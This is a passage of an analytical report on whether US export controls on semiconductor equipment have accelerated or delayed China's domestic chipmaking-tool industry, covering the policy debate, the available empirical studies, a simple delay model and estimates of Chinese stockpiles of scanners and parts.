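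Such fear can also cost American companies sales that are still legal. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad controls imposed by the United States alone have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without any American tools, because customers no longer consider American suppliers reliable. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that controls might similarly push fabs to work more closely with domestic lithography toolmakers, according to 聯合新聞網. If domestic scanners got more testing on production lines as a result, they could improve faster than outsiders expect. ASML, which would lose sales under the MATCH Act, makes the same argument against it.

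### The case that Beijing's policy came first

China set out to replace foreign tools long before the United States restricted them. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, traces the policy to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology and set up large state projects to achieve it. The 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. It also called for domestic EUV machines before 2030. The Shenzhen laboratory's target of 2028 is close to that last deadline, which Beijing set more than two years before the ZTE case. However, China's more aggressive drive to recruit chip experts abroad began only in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked EUV sales.

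FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, makes the same point in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), which calls President Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance long-standing party doctrine.

If Beijing would have spent the money anyway, the controls mainly deprive Chinese toolmakers of the foreign components and expertise they used to learn from. Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell them critical components and expert advice. Foreign toolmakers also helped Chinese chipmakers plan their fabs, trained their staff and, according to people in the industry, sometimes developed advanced processes for them under contract. Engineers who can't buy a foreign generator to measure, take apart and test beside a Chinese version have to work from older samples.

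Allen also points to industries that China came to dominate without American controls. China leads the world in solar cells and in the machines that make them, some of which Naura makes. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory got more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and the suppliers that grew with it now also serve its Chinese rivals. Open trade evidently doesn't prevent China from replacing foreign products, and foreign companies can even help.

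The comparison with solar cells has limits, because a discount big enough to sell a slightly worse solar panel may not cover the value of the wafers that a slightly worse etcher ruins. Fabs therefore have more reason than most buyers to refuse domestic tools, a problem that controls may have solved. China also fell behind its own lithography targets, so ambition and subsidies alone were not enough. In September 2024, Bernstein expected China to beat the 2015 roadmap's goals for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials.

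Allen uses a thought experiment to argue that selling to China would not keep it dependent. If the United States offered to sell it nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and continue to fund its own shipyards. This is convincing for the Chinese state, which would be the only customer for submarines, but less so for fabs, which have to make chips that work and until recently preferred to buy the best foreign tool.

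The two camps at CSIS disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Allen accepts that the ZTE case made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools much more, but he distinguishes wanting the tools from being able to build them. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased the desire but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy American help. By 2022, in his view, the desire could hardly grow, so the later controls mainly took away the help. In the other camp, Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment in research at home.

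If Allen is right about the timing, weak controls are the worst choice, because they frighten Chinese customers into buying domestic tools while Chinese toolmakers can still buy foreign parts for them.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese toolmakers would have done without export controls. They have grown quickly since 2022, but so have China's chip factories, its subsidies and the demand for AI chips, and any of these would have helped toolmakers such as Naura even without American restrictions.

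Claims about the effect of controls often don't account for what would have happened without them. ECNS, a Chinese state news service, reported that controls were spurring self-sufficiency and that three Chinese toolmakers were among the world's top 20 in 2025, up from one in 2022. SMEE ranked 20th. The ranking shows that these companies grew faster than their rivals, but not how they would have ranked without the controls.

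The same objection applies to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported in September by Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. The bank counted 229 listings on the Star Market, Shanghai's stock exchange for technology companies. The count has no comparison group. Beijing opened the Star Market in 2019 to help such companies raise money, so many of them would probably have listed without the controls. Hengyunchang, for example, joined in January 2026, but it was already selling generators in volume in 2020, two years before the main controls on chipmaking tools.

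Growth rates before and after the controls are no better evidence. Allen collected the research spending of China's eight largest listed toolmakers and found that it had risen very quickly since 2015, though its percentage growth slowed after 2021. This pattern doesn't fit the simple claim that controls caused the boom. But percentage growth usually slows as companies get bigger, and Chinese fabs were also buying foreign tools early, which may have temporarily reduced orders for domestic toolmakers. Allen says the data can't settle the matter.

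China's requirement that new fab capacity use at least 50 percent domestic equipment also makes the effects of American controls harder to isolate. The rule leads fabs to choose Chinese tools even where foreign ones are still available, according to a Reuters report carried by SoylentNews. Its effects are indirect effects of the controls if officials introduced it because of them, but should be attributed to Chinese policy if officials would have introduced it anyway. A researcher who excluded the rule's effects might therefore exclude part of what the controls had caused.

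Comparing types of tool can mislead about the effect of controls. Chinese firms have gained a lot in cleaning and almost nothing in EUV lithography, where the controls are strictest. But governments restricted EUV machines partly because they are so hard to make, and Chinese firms would have been slow to build them even without controls. A fairer test would follow similar tools on either side of a control threshold, such as two deposition machines of which only one is precise enough to need a licence. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares trade in individual products, but it measures where China bought its tools (more from Europe, Japan and Singapore), not how well China could make them.

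### Studies that have a comparison group

The most useful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older American rule. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after companies objected and officials reviewed the list. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

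Affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost supply. The firms' research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. The rule also reduced their sales by 3.4 percent.

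The more relevant result for components is about the Chinese companies that supplied these firms with the same kinds of goods. Their patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361 percent, while their other applications barely changed. But the rise was from a very low level. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier a year, which implies a change from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

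These results warrant caution. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another check, on a much smaller sample, weakened more of the results. The study's supplier records begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same relationships existed earlier. Some suppliers may have won these customers after 2007 because they had innovated, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

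China's long-term science plan may also explain the rise in patents. Beijing launched it only a year before the BIS rule, which covered the goods that mattered most to China's military. If the plan favoured the same technologies, patents in them would have risen without any American control. However, private firms accounted for most of the response, and a state plan would probably have had a strong effect on state-owned firms, though the sample included few of those.

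Jaya Wen, one of the researchers, said in Forbes India's *How US trade sanctions fueled China's innovation surge* that the paper was the first to show clear causal evidence of a surge in innovation. But the paper follows firms only until 2013 and leaves open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. Even after a firm patents a generator, it still has much work to do before a fab will accept one.

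Evidence on the Entity List is more mixed. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not. It estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent, but did not noticeably make firms more likely to fail. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed companies had enough data. The study also could not determine whether some of the lost revenue had moved to new, unlisted affiliates of the listed companies.

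These averages are probably weak evidence about toolmakers. The study covered only companies with at least three years of data after a listing and ended in 2024, so it can't include Naura or Piotech, which BIS listed that December. Naura's revenue rose by 31 percent the following year. A listed company may well shrink if most of its customers are abroad, but Naura sells mainly to Chinese fabs looking for alternatives to American tools.

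Studies disagree about how controls affect innovation. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that found more research or patenting after a company's listing. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, similarly used listing dates and concluded that listed firms turned to Chinese suppliers, which then had a bigger market and innovated more. But *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that restrictions reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. The harm was smaller for firms that already had many patents and for firms in fields where China was close to the American level.

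The conflicting findings may partly reflect whether each control restricted goods or expertise. A company that loses a component can try to develop its own or pay a local supplier to do so, but an experienced colleague is harder to replace. This would fit both sides of the CSIS debate, since losing access to goods would encourage companies to develop substitutes, while losing expertise would slow that work. It would also suggest that Chinese toolmakers with strong research teams, such as AMEC, can cope with a cut-off better than newer companies.

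Comparing listed with unlisted firms also leaves out effects on the whole industry. YMTC changed its suppliers years before Washington restricted it, so unlisted firms don't show what Chinese firms would do without controls. If every firm speeds up its research because it fears controls, the difference between the two groups can be zero even though the total effect is large.

### A simple model of delay

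Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese toolmakers would take seven years to replace a foreign component with a domestic one if there were no export controls. A complete cut-off gives them a stronger reason to hurry, so they replace it in five. They have three years of stock when the cut-off begins.

| Year after the cut-off begins | No control | Control, 3 years of stock | Control, 5 years of stock |
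|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Imported part | Part from stock | Part from stock |
| 4 and 5 | Imported part | Shortage | Part from stock |
| 6 and 7 | Imported part | Domestic part | Domestic part |
| 8 onwards | Domestic part | Domestic part | Domestic part |

The shortage lasts from when the stock runs out until the domestic part is ready, so there is none if the stock lasts that long. With three years of stock, the control causes a two-year shortage and brings the domestic part forward by two years. With five years of stock, it only brings the domestic part forward.

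The next table changes the assumptions to match what each side believes.

| Assumption | Ready without control (years) | Ready with control (years) | Stock (years) | Shortage (years) | Domestic part brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 years |
| Large stock | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 years |
| Beijing was already doing all it could | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 years |
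| Toolmakers lose foreign parts to learn from | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6 | Delayed by 2 years |
| Fear had already sped up the work | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 years |

Critics of controls have roughly the first two rows in mind, while defenders believe in one of the lower three. The last row especially matters for decisions made now. If Chinese companies have been hurrying since 2018 because they expect a cut-off, imposing the control now would add a shortage but little further acceleration, and withholding it would not persuade China to slow down. Allen believes that no change in American policy would make China give up its efforts. But fear of a cut-off can still grow, and Chinese fabs that now only test domestic scanners might order them in large numbers if ASML's sales to China stopped.

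Two years of shortage also have different effects from two years of acceleration. During the shortage, China makes fewer tools than it otherwise would. In years six and seven, it has the component with or without the control, so having a domestic version does not necessarily let it make more tools. But American and allied suppliers lose those sales, and their governments can no longer threaten to cut off the part in a crisis. A domestic part that arrives early may also be better by year eight, since its maker has had two more years to improve it.

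A government might accept that tradeoff if it expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI, but one expecting a long rivalry has more reason to worry about losing its suppliers' Chinese market and its leverage over China.

Real components are more complicated, in ways that can support either side. If a toolmaker's production grows by 30 percent a year, a stock that would last three years at the current rate will run out in about two years and five months. A large stock can also give toolmakers less reason to hurry. If five years of stock led them to finish the domestic part in six years instead of five, the control would cause a year of shortage and bring the part forward by only one year.

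A machine also needs all its parts. Suppose toolmakers have enough foreign generators for two years and domestic ones will be ready by then, but they have enough foreign chucks for three years and domestic ones will take six. Once the chucks ran out, toolmakers could not build complete machines for three years, however good the domestic generators were. Controls on a few chokepoint components might therefore slow a toolmaker even while they speed up its replacement of most other parts.

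### Stocks of tools and parts

The stock China has built up is easiest to estimate for lithography. Nick Brown's think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, calculated that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 immersion DUV scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026, according to World Journal. About 270 were ASML's NXT:1980i, 28 were newer models and about 45 were older ones. Purchases sped up after the Dutch government announced restrictions on better scanners in 2023. Chinese fabs spent more than $13 billion on NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 2025, or roughly $73 million each.

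Shilov (2026) reported the estimate in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* but had doubts about the numbers. The word "stockpiled" is also misleading, because the count includes every scanner that these fabs imported over 14 years. Many are already in use, and the think tank did not subtract those that fabs had retired or re-exported. Only machines that a fab bought ahead of its needs can reduce the effect of a cut-off.

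Even so, scanners probably don't limit China's output of AI chips at present. The think tank estimates that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with all the other tools it needs, could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. At that rate, 270 scanners could support 27 million a year, many times what China makes. Most of the scanners are presumably making other chips, and advanced fabs may lack other tools or lose too many chips to defects. Fabs could move some scanners to AI chips if imports stopped.

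The most specific figure for an unused stock comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in early September 2026 that CXMT and YMTC, China's leading memory makers, had enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik* adds that YMTC, which has about 14 percent of the world market for flash memory, wants to double its output in the next few years. Three years is a long time relative to such ambitious plans. The *Financial Times* report does not show that SMIC or Huawei's fabs, which make the AI processors, have a similar reserve.

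If ASML's sales to the two memory makers had stopped that month, the memory makers' stored scanners would have lasted until about September 2029. UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031, so the shortage in the model would last between zero and a little over two years. If the memory makers needed scanners good enough for 7-nanometre chips, which the AI Futures Project expects between 2032 and 2038, the shortage would last from a little over two years to about nine. Both calculations assume that the stored machines work when the fabs need them and that someone can install and repair them.

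There is much less information about parts. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had already bought. Allen infers that many tools had not yet been installed. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling a month later. But Chinese fabs bought about as many immersion scanners in 2025 as in 2024, so either they had not bought as far ahead as the executives thought, or fear of new controls outweighed the lack of space.

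None of these executives gave a number for spare parts, and toolmakers' stocks of components are just as unclear. An inventory total in yuan, such as Naura's, doesn't show how long a toolmaker could keep building, since one with four years of generators but six months of chucks can build complete etchers for only six months. To predict the effect of cutting off a component, a government would need to know how many each toolmaker holds and how quickly it uses them, and Chinese companies have good reason to keep both secret.
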